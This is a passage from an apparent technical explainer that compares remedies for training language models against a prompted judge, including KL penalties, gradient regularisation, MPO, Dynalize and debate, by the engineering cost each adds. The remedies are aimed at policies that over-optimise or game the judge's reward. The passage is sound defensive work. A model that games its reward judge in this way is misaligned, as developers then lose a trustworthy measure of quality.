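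### What each remedy adds

A prompted judge was expected to simplify training in four ways: it would need no preference data, there would be no scorer to train, anyone could read and edit its standards, and the training loop would be ordinary except for one extra model to call. The table shows how much of this simplicity remains with each remedy.

| Remedy | Added during training | Other work | Simplicity that survives |
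|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Nothing | Rating several checkpoints | Nearly all |
| KL penalty | A frozen copy of the starting model | Choosing a penalty weight | Nearly all |
| Gradient regularisation | A second gradient calculation per update | Choosing two settings | Nearly all |
| Several judges | Another model and another call per rollout for each judge | Putting scores on a common scale | Most, at several times the judging cost |
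| Instructions revised during training (MPO) | A second prompted model and a revision loop | Checking each new rubric | No data or scorer training, but the standard keeps changing |
| Penalties on a reward model (Dynalize) | A model to propose penalties and a judge call per rollout | Preference data and reward model training | Little, as it keeps the reward model and adds a judge |
| Scorer retrained during training | Repeated scorer training | Fresh labels or checkable outcomes | Almost none |
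| Debate | A critic trained with the policy, and a word limit | Balancing the two players | No data or separate scorer, but a much harder training run |

A developer who has switched to a prompted judge could add gradient regularisation or a KL penalty and still have a simple system. Gradient regularisation has better results against a prompted judge than the KL penalty, though they come from one research group's experiments on small models. MPO is a reasonable next step for open-ended tasks, because it leaves the judge's weights unchanged and its standards in plain language. Debate has the best evidence of preventing a long decline when the judge is weaker than the policy, but a team that chose a prompted judge to save engineering time would probably spend more time on debate than it had saved.

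Developers also need a trustworthy measure of quality to set up any of these methods. Ackermann and colleagues compared settings by win rate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton could see the effect of longer critiques because they had the correct answers. For essays or advice, that measure would usually have to come from people, so a developer who prompts a judge still needs some human ratings.
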